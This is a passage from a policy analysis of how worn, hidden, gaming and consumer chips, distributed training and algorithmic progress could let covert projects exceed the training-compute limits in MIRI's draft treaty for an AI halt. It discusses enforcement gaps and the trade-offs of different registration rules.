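Wear is a bigger obstacle to small projects that depend on very long runs. A hundred H100s would need 16 years to repeat GPT-4's training computation if none failed. At a 3% annual failure rate, they would need 22 years. At 9%, they would never finish. The chips would last 10.6 years on average, so together they would provide about 1,060 of the 1,600 chip-years the run requires.

A project could make up for expected losses by starting with more chips. Without failures, 8,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in ten years. To finish in the same time, the project would have to start with about 9,300 at a 3% annual loss, 12,400 at 9% and 20,000 at 20%. So ordinary wear increases the number of chips a well-supplied state would have to hide, but it doesn't rule out a ten-year run.

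Failure rates also matter for the declared chips. MIRI's draft would let factories replace chips as they wear out. If the declared stock were 20 million H100-equivalents, owners would need 600,000 replacements in the first year at a 3% loss, or 1.8 million at 9%. If inspectors allowed for 9% when the real rate was 3%, owners could accumulate 1.2 million surplus H100-equivalents in that year. Inspectors should therefore approve a replacement only after they have seen the broken chip, as the draft's rules on destruction would allow.

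### Spare parts and software support

A processor can't run without a working server. Ordinary computer makers would still make fans, cables and many power supplies during a halt, but an eight-chip H100 server also needs a specialized circuit board and the switches that connect its chips. If nobody made those parts, one failed board could put eight working processors out of use. Owners could take parts from other broken servers for a while, which is one reason the draft bans unauthorized salvage.

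Large clusters also need spare chips to keep running through temporary faults. Each of Delta's GPU servers was unavailable for about 9 or 10 minutes a day on average. Cui and colleagues estimate that keeping a large job available 99.9% of the time would take 5% more hardware than the job alone requires. A covert project could accept more interruptions, but it would then take longer to finish.

Software support ends before many chips fail. In August 2025, eight years after launching the V100's generation, Nvidia dropped that generation from version 13.0 of CUDA, its software for running calculations on GPUs. A V100 still works with older versions, but its owner loses access to improvements and security fixes, and may have to adapt newer AI programs to run on it. That is a nuisance for a company with few engineers, but a state project could maintain its own software.

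Controls like FlexHEG, which require regular signed updates, could shorten the useful life of a hidden chip. Chips already sold don't need such updates, so their owners can run them until the hardware fails.

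## How much training capacity is in gaming GPUs and older hardware

A working ten-year-old chip matters to a halt only if someone can use it in a training run above the limit. Based on speed alone, a few hundred gaming cards or old data-center chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, within a year. In practice, a run would take more chips because their memories are small and the links between them are slow. How many more depends mostly on whether the hardware is in one building or scattered across homes and offices.

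### How the hardware compares

Most of the figures below come from Nvidia's datasheets and architecture papers. The RTX 5090's speed is from HMC Tech's database, and the PlayStation 5 figures are from Sony's specifications. All speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity.

| Hardware | Speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Fastest link | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
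| H100 (2022) | 990 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | 400 W |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 32 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 300 GB/s | 300 W |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 210 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | 575 W |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 165 | 24 GB | 1.0 TB/s | 64 GB/s | 450 W |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 71 | 24 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 113 GB/s | 350 W |
| PlayStation 5 (2020) | 21 | 16 GB | 0.45 TB/s | 0.25 GB/s | about 200 W |

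The A100 is five years older than the RTX 5090, but it is faster, has more memory and better links between chips, and draws less power. Missing a thousand A100s would therefore leave a bigger gap in a registry than missing a thousand RTX 5090s.

The V100 is a closer match for gaming hardware. An RTX 4090 does about a third more arithmetic per second, but the V100 has more memory and a link to other GPUs that is nearly five times as fast. The V100's main drawback is that it doesn't support bfloat16, the 16-bit format most developers now use for training. It has to use an older format, which takes more care because very small numbers can be rounded to zero.

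The RTX 3090 was the last of Nvidia's top gaming cards with an NVLink connector, which could join only two cards. The PlayStation 5's network port is 3,600 times slower than the H100's NVLink, and Sony doesn't let owners install their own AI software. Consoles therefore add very little to anyone's ability to train a model, although they add a lot to estimates of the world's computing power.

### Why memory and links matter as much as speed

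A chip needs far more memory to train a model than to run it. A common training method uses about 16 bytes per weight, because the chip stores the weight, the gradient used to update it, a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. At that rate, an H100 can hold at most 5 billion weights and an RTX 4090 1.5 billion, with no room left for working data.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that developers get the best results from a given amount of computation by training on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. By this rule of thumb, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP suits a model with about 90 billion weights, which needs 1,440 GB of memory. A single copy therefore takes up at least 18 H100s or 60 RTX 4090s, so the cards have to work together however fast each one is.

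Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, is less of a problem for gaming cards. Their memory is slower than an H100's, but not relative to their computing speed. An H100 has to do about 300 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits busy, while an RTX 4090 has to do only about 160.

The main weakness of gaming GPUs for training is the slow links between them. An RTX 4090 does about 2,600 operations in the time it takes to exchange one byte with another card, compared with 1,100 for an H100. These figures are for cards in the same machine. Between machines, the gap between computing speed and link speed can be thousands of times wider, depending on the network. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips in an ordinary training run update one another several times a second, so even short delays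 add up.

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that even in purpose-built data centers, moving data will begin to limit training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

### What 640 gaming cards could do

An RTX 4090 has about one-sixth of an H100's 16-bit speed, so 96 of them match the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft exempts from monitoring. Suppose each card achieves 30% utilization:

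165 × 10¹² × 0.3 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year

At that rate, 96 cards would take almost seven years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and 640 cards would take one year. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of Grok 4's, would take 320,000 cards one year. The table shows the same calculation for the other hardware.

| Hardware | Units for 10²⁴ FLOP in a year | Units for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year |
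|---|---|---|
| H100 | 107 | 53,000 |
| A100 | 340 | 170,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 500 | 250,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 640 | 320,000 |
| V100 | 850 | 420,000 |
| RTX 3090 | 1,500 | 740,000 |
| PlayStation 5 | 5,100 | 2.6 million |

At the RTX 4090's launch price of about $1,600, 640 cards would cost about $1 million. They would draw 288 kilowatts, not counting the computers around them or the cooling. A medium-sized company could easily buy and power that many.

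The larger run would need between an eighth and a quarter of all the top gaming cards in use. The cards alone would draw 144 megawatts, as much as a large data center. Only a state or a very large company could attempt it, and either would probably find data-center chips easier to work with.

### What the calculation leaves out

The 30% utilization assumes good network connections between the cards. If they spent more time waiting for data from one another and utilization fell to 10%, the 640 cards would do a third as much work in a year.

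Training is less efficient when the cards are spread across many sites. Suppose the cards were in 80 machines of eight cards each, and the machines trained separate copies of the model and combined the copies from time to time. Epoch AI estimates that this kind of training reduces effective compute by a factor of 1.5 with eight sites and by more with larger numbers, which implies a factor of about 2.3 with 80. The training run would then be equivalent to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in a single data center.

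Each machine would also have to hold the whole model. Eight RTX 4090s have a total of 192 GB of memory, enough to train a model with about 10 billion weights while leaving room for working data. Such a model is much too small to make good use of 10²⁴ FLOP. By Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla formula, it would be only about as good as a well-proportioned model trained with a fifth as much computation. Even with unlimited further training, it would not match a well-proportioned model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

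| Change to the assumptions | What 640 cards achieve in a year (equivalent FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ |
| 10% utilization instead of 30% | 3 × 10²³ |
| 80 separate machines that combine their work occasionally | 4 × 10²³ |
| Model limited to 10 billion weights | 2 × 10²³ |
| Half the time spent on experiments and failed runs | 5 × 10²³ |
| 3% of the cards fail during the year | 9.8 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | 2 × 10²⁴ |

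Some of these losses come together. Cards scattered across 80 homes or offices would suffer from both the separate machines and the small model, which would leave them with the equivalent of less than 10²³ FLOP. The same cards in one building with a good network could avoid most of both losses. (A treaty that counts operations would treat the two runs alike, although the scattered one would produce a much weaker model.)

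Memory is a bigger obstacle to the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model sized to make the best use of that much compute would have about 2 trillion weights, and one copy would fill the memory of more than 1,300 RTX 4090s. Scattered owners couldn't each hold a copy, so they would have to split the model between them and pass intermediate results over the internet at every step.

A halt that lasted decades would give small groups of cards time for larger training runs. In ten years, 64 cards could do as much as 640 do in one. Failed cards would be easy to replace if shops still sold new ones, and the model would be small enough to train on several machines in one room.

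### Gaming GPUs in China

Chinese companies are the most likely large-scale users of gaming cards for AI, because export controls keep them from buying the best data-center chips. IAPS simulated how many cards a determined Chinese buyer could collect by 2035 and concluded that a well-funded effort could build a supercomputer from hundreds of thousands or even millions of them. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number by about two-thirds.

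A high-end gaming card costs less than a tenth as much as a data-center GPU and offers three to six times the theoretical speed per dollar, so money isn't the main constraint. The RTX 4090's specifications give about the same range. It costs $1,600, compared with $28,000 for an H100, and has 2.9 times the speed per dollar when it keeps running totals at 32 bits, or 5.8 times in a faster mode that keeps them at 16 bits.

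IAPS estimates that, in practice, data-center GPUs would train large models about three times faster than gaming GPUs in 2025 and five times faster in 2035. The gap would widen because data-center chips are improving faster, and because manufacturers have reasons to make gaming cards worse at AI so that companies buy the more expensive data-center ones. The table of specifications shows a sixfold gap between an RTX 4090 and an H100, but IAPS may have assumed the RTX 4090's faster mode, in which the gap is threefold.

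Gaming cards are awkward to fit into servers, and Nvidia's license for their software forbids most uses in data centers, which also limits warranty and support. IAPS thinks a substantial engineering effort could probably overcome the technical obstacles. According to news reports, Chinese workshops already rebuild gaming cards with more memory or in a shape that suits a server, and resellers stockpile them.

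IAPS thought such a stockpile could quickly repeat GPT-4's training and, within five years, train a model with as much computation as it expected the then-unreleased GPT-5 to use. The stockpile still wouldn't be enough to keep up with the leading AI companies, and it would probably provide a fifth or less of the computing power that China gets from its own AI chips. Chinese buyers therefore have little reason to depend on gaming cards unless domestic chip production falls short of their expectations.

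A halt would change that, because if inspectors were watching Huawei's factories and counting its chips, a stock of gaming cards would be far more valuable to a covert project than it is to a Chinese company today. A million cards, each with a third of an H100's practical training speed, would equal about 330,000 H100s, slightly more than Plan A's 1.5% margin of missed chips at the end of 2025. But the cards would need to be in large, well-connected buildings, which are the easiest sites to detect.

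### Training over slow connections

Owners without a data center would have to connect their chips over the internet. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* puts internet links at 100 to 1,000 times slower than those inside a data center. Pluralis develops training over the internet, so it has an interest in showing that the gap is manageable. The gap is wider for households, whose typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second is more than 6,000 times slower than the 400-gigabit connections common between AI servers.

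In an ordinary training run, the sites would exchange their updates to the weights after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, one such exchange at 60 megabits per second would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

Developers have found two main ways to reduce the time spent on exchanges. One is to make them less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. The sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance.

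The other is to send less data each time. Rounding each number from 32 bits to 8 or 4 makes the message four to eight times smaller. Sites can also send only the largest changes and add the rest to a later message, so the small changes arrive late instead of getting lost.

The start-up Prime Intellect used these methods in 2024 to train a model, INTELLECT-1, across several continents. The sites computed for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then exchanged 8-bit updates for 7 minutes, so they spent 84% of the time computing. If they had exchanged 32-bit updates after every step, each 23 seconds of computing would have required about 28 minutes of communication, and they would have spent little more than 1% of the time computing.

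Some developers split the model between sites instead of giving each site a full copy. Each site holds a few layers and passes its results to the next, so cards with little memory can help train a large model. Sites also spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data as the model grows, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data passed between sites but quadruples the arithmetic. Pluralis has compressed this data by up to 100-fold.

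Less communication makes training less efficient, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and combining them loses some of what each has learned. Epoch AI, drawing on experiments at Google, finds that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. By simple extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data center to produce an equally good model.

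Nobody has tested that extrapolation to 10,000 sites. The experiments used far fewer, and the methods are improving. Even a sixfold loss might not stop a covert project, which could run for longer.

### What distributed training has achieved so far

Large companies are also interested in training across several sites, mainly because enough electricity is hard to get in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this kind of training from community projects, in which independent owners pool their hardware over the internet. Inspectors enforcing a halt would already know about the dozen giant sites, so the community projects are a better guide to what leftover chips could do.

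The table compares three of the largest with Grok 4's training run and with MIRI's limit. The total for Consilience is the top of Epoch AI's range for the largest runs of 2025. The total for Covenant-72B is calculated from its size and the roughly 1.1 trillion tokens its developers say they used.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Training FLOP | Share of Grok 4's run | Share of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
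| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% | 6% |
| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | up to 6 × 10²³ | 0.1% | up to 60% |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | about 5 × 10²³ | 0.1% | about 50% |

INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were trained on data-center chips, not gaming cards. INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s, while each Covenant-72B participant supplied a server with eight of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s. The projects show that data-center chips can train a model together over the internet, but they are weak evidence that gaming cards could do the same at that scale.

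Covenant-72B made better use of its hardware than INTELLECT-1 did. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that Covenant-72B's participants spent 94.5% of their time computing and compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. That compression would shrink a 288 GB update to about 2 GB, which a household connection could send in under five minutes.

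Both models performed about as well as expected for the computation used to train them. Epoch AI finds that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small Chinese model trained in the ordinary way at around the same time with a similar amount of computation. Covenant-72B's developers say it is competitive with ordinary models trained with as much computation or more. They were assessing their own model, but the two results suggest that the losses are modest when there are few sites.

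The best evidence on gaming hardware comes from Pluralis, which used a volunteer network to train a model with 7.5 billion weights, about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B. Its method splits the model between participants, so their hardware doesn't need much memory.

Rahman, who works at MIRI, concludes that distributed training could exceed the limits in MIRI's draft, and recommends that registration rules count memory as well as speed. Scher and colleagues designed those limits partly on the assumption that small, poorly connected sets of chips can't do large-scale training. A memory rule would require registration of smaller groups of A100s and other data-center chips, which have a lot of memory for their speed. It would also require registration of smaller groups of gaming cards, since an RTX 4090 has almost twice as much memory per unit of speed as an H100.

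### Reinforcement learning suits gaming cards better

After training a model on text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and the developers adjust the weights to favor the approaches that worked. Generating the answers takes much of the computation, and each machine can do its share alone.

This makes slow links less of a problem, because machines can generate answers with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date while the new weights are still arriving. Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 machines helped improve an existing model with 32 billion weights. The machines that generated answers did four times as much computation as those that adjusted the weights.

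Gaming cards are also relatively good at generating answers, because the speed of that work depends mainly on memory bandwidth. An RTX 4090 has 30% of an H100's memory bandwidth but only 17% of its arithmetic speed, so relative to an H100 it is nearly twice as useful for generating answers as for ordinary training. Three RTX 4090s together have enough memory to hold a model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each.

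MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for training new ones. By the earlier arithmetic, 64 RTX 4090s could do that much training in a year, yet they equal only about 11 H100s, too few to count as a covered cluster. On gaming hardware, the limit on further training therefore looks much harder to enforce than the limit on training new models.

Consumer devices are even better suited to running finished models. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, expects an immediate gain of 30 to 40% if American laptops and other local devices shared inference with data centers (*Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, 2025). That wouldn't breach a halt, which leaves inference alone, but it shows why estimates of consumer computing power can sound alarming but be a poor guide to training capacity.

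### How far distributed training might grow

Epoch AI calculates that the largest distributed training runs grew 600,000-fold from a low starting point between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year. The largest ordinary runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade. It thinks technical limits probably won't stop distributed runs from growing much larger, but the projects won't be able to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found ran at about 1/300 of the effective speed of the largest data centers.

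Two earlier projects suggest the possible range. Folding@home, whose volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A 100-day training run at that speed would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as GPT-4's training. Bitcoin mining is larger, with equipment worth about $30 billion. That much money would pay for an AI data center that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

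From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that distributed networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as they had used by 2025. The current growth rate could then last another three to six years. The range is wide, and neither case closely resembles distributed training, because Folding@home's computers hardly needed to communicate and Bitcoin miners bought their machines because mining was profitable.

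Even the bottom of the range, 50 times the 6 × 10²³ FLOP of the largest distributed runs, is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 30 times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. If distributed runs kept growing 20-fold a year, they would also have doubled in about three months and passed the limit during 2026.

These projections assume that projects can recruit openly and buy new hardware. Under a halt, organizers couldn't advertise a banned run to thousands of strangers, any of whom might report it. Governments could also shut down the networks that exist today. Epoch AI's figures are therefore more useful as an estimate of what the technology would allow than as a forecast of what people would do during a halt.

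Research on these methods will probably continue for commercial reasons. Google DeepMind and Meta have both published important work on them. According to Epoch AI, the motives include using older hardware and continuing to train when machines fail. Both capabilities would also help someone who had to work with aging chips.

### Does a tenth of a percent mean that distributed training is harmless?

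Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that chip controls needn't extend to consumer devices. He notes that the largest successful distributed training run had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and that it used data-center chips. Both points are correct if the frontier model is Grok 4. Covenant-72B used about 0.1% as much computation as Grok 4 and was trained on B200s, which are data-center chips.

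By late 2026, the share was probably smaller. If the largest ordinary training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, they would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Covenant-72B's compute would be about 0.01% of that. This supports Alexander's case for Plan A, where a secret project's relative size matters.

However, MIRI's draft sets a fixed limit on training computation, and Covenant-72B, a public project with volunteers, used about half of it. Doubling the length of the run or the number of servers would have taken it past the limit. Distributed training could therefore threaten a halt despite the 0.1% figure, which doesn't compare it with that limit.

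A few distributed runs slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP would breach the treaty but wouldn't necessarily threaten anyone. The treaty sets its limit some way below the models that MIRI fears, and dozens of models had passed that limit by mid-2025 without causing a catastrophe.

### Could phones and laptops train a frontier model?

Alexander also cites Plan A's estimate that a frontier training run would need about 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He gives no assumptions for it, but Folding@home offers a way to check whether it is reasonable.

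According to Gensyn's *GPT@home*, about 2 million volunteer devices produced Folding@home's peak speed, an average of 1.2 trillion FLOP per second each. At that rate, one device could do about 10¹⁹ FLOP in 100 days, so a run the size of Grok 4's would take 48 million devices if nothing were lost. With the sixfold loss that Epoch AI extrapolates for 10,000 sites, it would take about 290 million. If the world has 6 billion phones and computers, that is about 5% of them, which is the bottom of Plan A's range.

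The share depends heavily on the assumed length and size of the training run. It falls to just over 1% if the run lasts a full year instead of 100 days, and rises to about 38% for a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. The sixfold loss is also too low for hundreds of millions of devices, because the loss grows with the number of sites. The estimate in *AI 2040* is plausible, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

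Phones would probably do worse than the Folding@home average, since many of its volunteers had desktop computers with graphics cards. A phone with 8 GB of memory could hold at most half a billion weights during training. Holding one copy of a model with 2 trillion weights would take at least 4,000 phones, which would have to exchange data over wireless connections at every training step. Phones also overheat and drain their batteries under a constant load.

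Advertised AI speeds make phones look much more capable than this. TechRadar's *The 1000 TOPS consumer* reports a forecast that one person's devices could together exceed 1,000 trillion operations per second by 2030, about half of an H100's 8-bit speed. But these ratings are for the low-precision arithmetic that phones use to run small models. The circuits that do this arithmetic aren't designed for training, and they have little memory and no fast links.

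The training run size that matters for a halt is 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Under the assumptions that gave the 5% figure, a run of that size would need about 570,000 devices for 100 days, or roughly one in 10,000 of the world's phones and computers. Folding@home had more than three times as many devices at its peak, but it was a well-known public project with a popular cause.

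A few hundred gaming cards with good connections could do the same work in a year. They would be cheaper and easier to manage than half a million phones and laptops, and far fewer people would know about the run. For people planning a halt, large purchases and collections of top gaming cards are therefore a more realistic concern than household devices.

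## How better algorithms change what leftover chips can train

MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is fixed, but developers can train more capable models within it each year as they find better ways to design models, select data and adjust weights. If algorithmic efficiency triples in a year, matching an earlier model takes a third of the computation, so a training run that needed 1,600 H100s would need only about 530. An unregistered chip can therefore become more useful every year without any change to its hardware.

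The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because much of the gain probably comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the term "software progress" instead for this reason.

### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by comparing how much computation older and newer models need to reach the same score. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

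Estimates of how much better algorithms have contributed to AI progress depend on the target score chosen for the comparison. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes better algorithms look unimportant, because early models could reach it with a little more computation. A hard target makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress, because early models might have needed an impossibly large training run to reach it.

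For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They start from a formula for how badly a model predicts text:

error = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants. The researchers assume that better methods make a model act as if it had more weights and more data, and that this gain grows exponentially with the calendar year. They fit the formula to hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and find that the computation needed to reach a given error fell about threefold a year, or 22,000-fold over the period.

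### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

Later estimates are higher, partly because they measure something different.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Computation needed to predict text equally well, initial training only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Computation needed for an equal score on AI tests | 6× | 2× to 50× |
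| MIRI, December 2025 | Computation needed to match a score that another model has already reached | 16× or 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's essay | The author's guess for all kinds of training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The sixfold estimate comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale. The paper uses families of similar models to work out how much a score rises with extra computation, and credits the rest of the improvement to better methods. Only 12 models were suitable, all from Meta's Llama series, and the estimate changes a lot depending on which of them are used.

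MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of about a dozen score levels, it finds the model that reached the level with the least computation so far, and tracks how quickly that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold. After considering other evidence, the author estimates 20-fold.

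The results for individual levels range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and one critic said this showed the method was unreliable. The critic also blamed the high figures on two wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but withdrew that claim when the author removed them and got 16-fold and 44-fold. The critic forecast that the computation needed for one particular score would fall about 13-fold in the following year, and the author forecast 20-fold.

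Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are evidence that algorithms are improving quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth as much computation to train and scored higher. That is equivalent to a 40-fold drop per year in the training computation needed for a given score. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so it needs less training computation partly because it uses more computation for each answer.

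Several sources estimate algorithmic progress at 3- to 4-fold a year, but their agreement may be a coincidence. Of the three estimates that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists, one is about training, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third comes from the falling price of running models.

MIRI's figure is most relevant to a covert project trying to reproduce something an AI company has already done, and is probably too high for one trying to go further. Developers can catch up quickly partly through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed for known capabilities but doesn't create new ones. Under a halt, further progress should therefore become harder once a project has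 matched the best models it can learn from.

### When one gaming card could replace 16 H100s

It takes 96 RTX 4090 gaming cards to match the speed of the largest cluster that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s. The time until a single card can train what the whole cluster could train at the start of a halt is:

years = log(96) ÷ log(yearly gain)

The table gives the answer for several rates of algorithmic progress. It also shows how far the 16-chip limit would have to fall to keep the same protection, and how long it would take until 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model as capable as Grok 4, which took about 500 times as much compute. The 1.2-fold rate is near the bottom of the published error ranges, which start at about 1.1-fold.

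| Gain per year | Limit needed after 1 year (H100s) | Limit needed after 2 years (H100s) | Years until one RTX 4090 matches 16 H100s | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 13 | 11 | 25 | 34 |
| 3× | 5.3 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6× | 2.7 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 16× | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 60× | 0.3 | 0.004 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

At any rate from threefold up, a fixed chip limit would lose most of its value within a few years.

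These times assume that memory is not a constraint, which favors the gaming card. In a year at 40% utilization, 16 H100s can do about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. By the Chinchilla rule, that suits a model with about 41 billion weights, which takes 650 GB of memory to train. If better methods reduced the model's ideal size and its training data by the same factor, a 96-fold saving in computation would shrink the model only about tenfold. Training it would still take 67 GB, more than the 24 GB on an RTX 4090.

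If algorithms improve threefold a year, waiting until the model fits on one card would take about 6 years instead of 4.2. If they improve 1.2-fold a year, it would take 36 years instead of 25. A machine with eight cards would have just about enough memory sooner, and could match the 16 H100s after 2.3 years of threefold improvement.

Chip failures offset little of this. If 9% of a hidden stock fails each year, the remaining chips can still do more than the original stock could, as long as algorithms improve by at least 10% a year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the stock's effective capacity would grow 2.7-fold annually, and if they improve 1.2-fold, it would grow by 9%. After 20 years, a hidden stock of 300,000 H100s would be down to 45,000, but with a yearly gain of 1.2-fold those could do what would have taken 1.7 million at the start. Failures would outweigh the gains only if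 the gains were very slow or failures were much more common. For example, a 20% annual loss would slightly outweigh a 1.2-fold gain.

### Do small training runs get the same benefit?

The calculation uses the same yearly gain for every size of training run, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that the gain varies with size. They trained small language models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most reduced the computation needed by less than half. Together, the improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains. Including published estimates for improvements the researchers didn't test brings the total to less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

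The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for most of the difference. Its advantage over the older LSTM design grows with the size of the training run, from 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, by Epoch AI's reading of the results. Gundlach and colleagues extend the trend to a typical notable model of 2023, at about 10²² FLOP, and estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the improvements. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule for balancing weights and data account for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over a decade might be only 20-fold.

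Despite this finding, people with hidden chips would already get most of the benefit of the Transformer. An H100 does 10¹⁶ FLOP in 25 seconds. A single RTX 4090 could do 2 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year, and 16 H100s could do more in that time than the typical 2023 model needed. The finding is more reassuring about future inventions, because some of them may help only in runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more.

The evidence also depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped below 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the older design, but the conclusions extend up to 10²³. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls it conclusive that algorithmic progress has mostly favored large runs, which seems too confident given that gap.

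### Would progress continue without large experiments?

If better algorithms pay off mainly in larger runs, a halt would slow algorithmic progress even without a ban on research. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured rate of progress can depend on growing computation, using a series of ever larger models that all have the same further improvement, splitting the model into parts that specialize. The series seems to become 63% more efficient every year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers throughout.

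Without the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, the reconstructed algorithmic gains come to 2.6-fold in 11 years, or about 9% a year, not counting better data. Losing 9% of chips each year would cancel that out. But in the same reconstruction, the switch to the Transformer accounts for a 352-fold gain, enough to offset about 60 years of losses at that rate. How long a halt could last may therefore depend less on the average rate of progress than on whether somebody makes another discovery that large.

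Large experiments also help researchers learn which ideas work. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Some useful ideas would have looked pointless in small models. Training GPT-2 to reason, for example, would probably not have helped it. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic advances would never have happened without cheaper computing.

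Better data may depend less on scale. An Epoch AI author thinks better data is the best explanation for why models improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. But AI companies spend billions of dollars on data, and a covert project could not hire thousands of people to write examples without attracting attention. It could generate data with existing models instead, although those models' abilities would limit how much this helped.

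A state with hundreds of thousands of hidden chips could still run large experiments. The slowdown would mostly affect small groups.

### Why MIRI would ban the research

Scher and colleagues write that they are "not excited" about restricting research, but they think chip limits would fail without such restrictions. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the size at which inspectors start monitoring clusters would have to fall by two-thirds each year to keep the same protection. Eventually the limit would have to cover consumer computers, which MIRI doesn't want anyone to monitor.

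MIRI's researchers also worry about sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at around 77-fold for the training runs of 2017, so a jump could be much larger than MIRI's example suggests. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computation than today's methods, and counting chips would then offer little protection.

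The ban would cover research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines inspections. Governments would enforce it through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also look for unapproved techniques in the medium-sized training runs that the treaty allows, since a new technique would be a sign of banned research. If progress continued anyway, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the lower limits.

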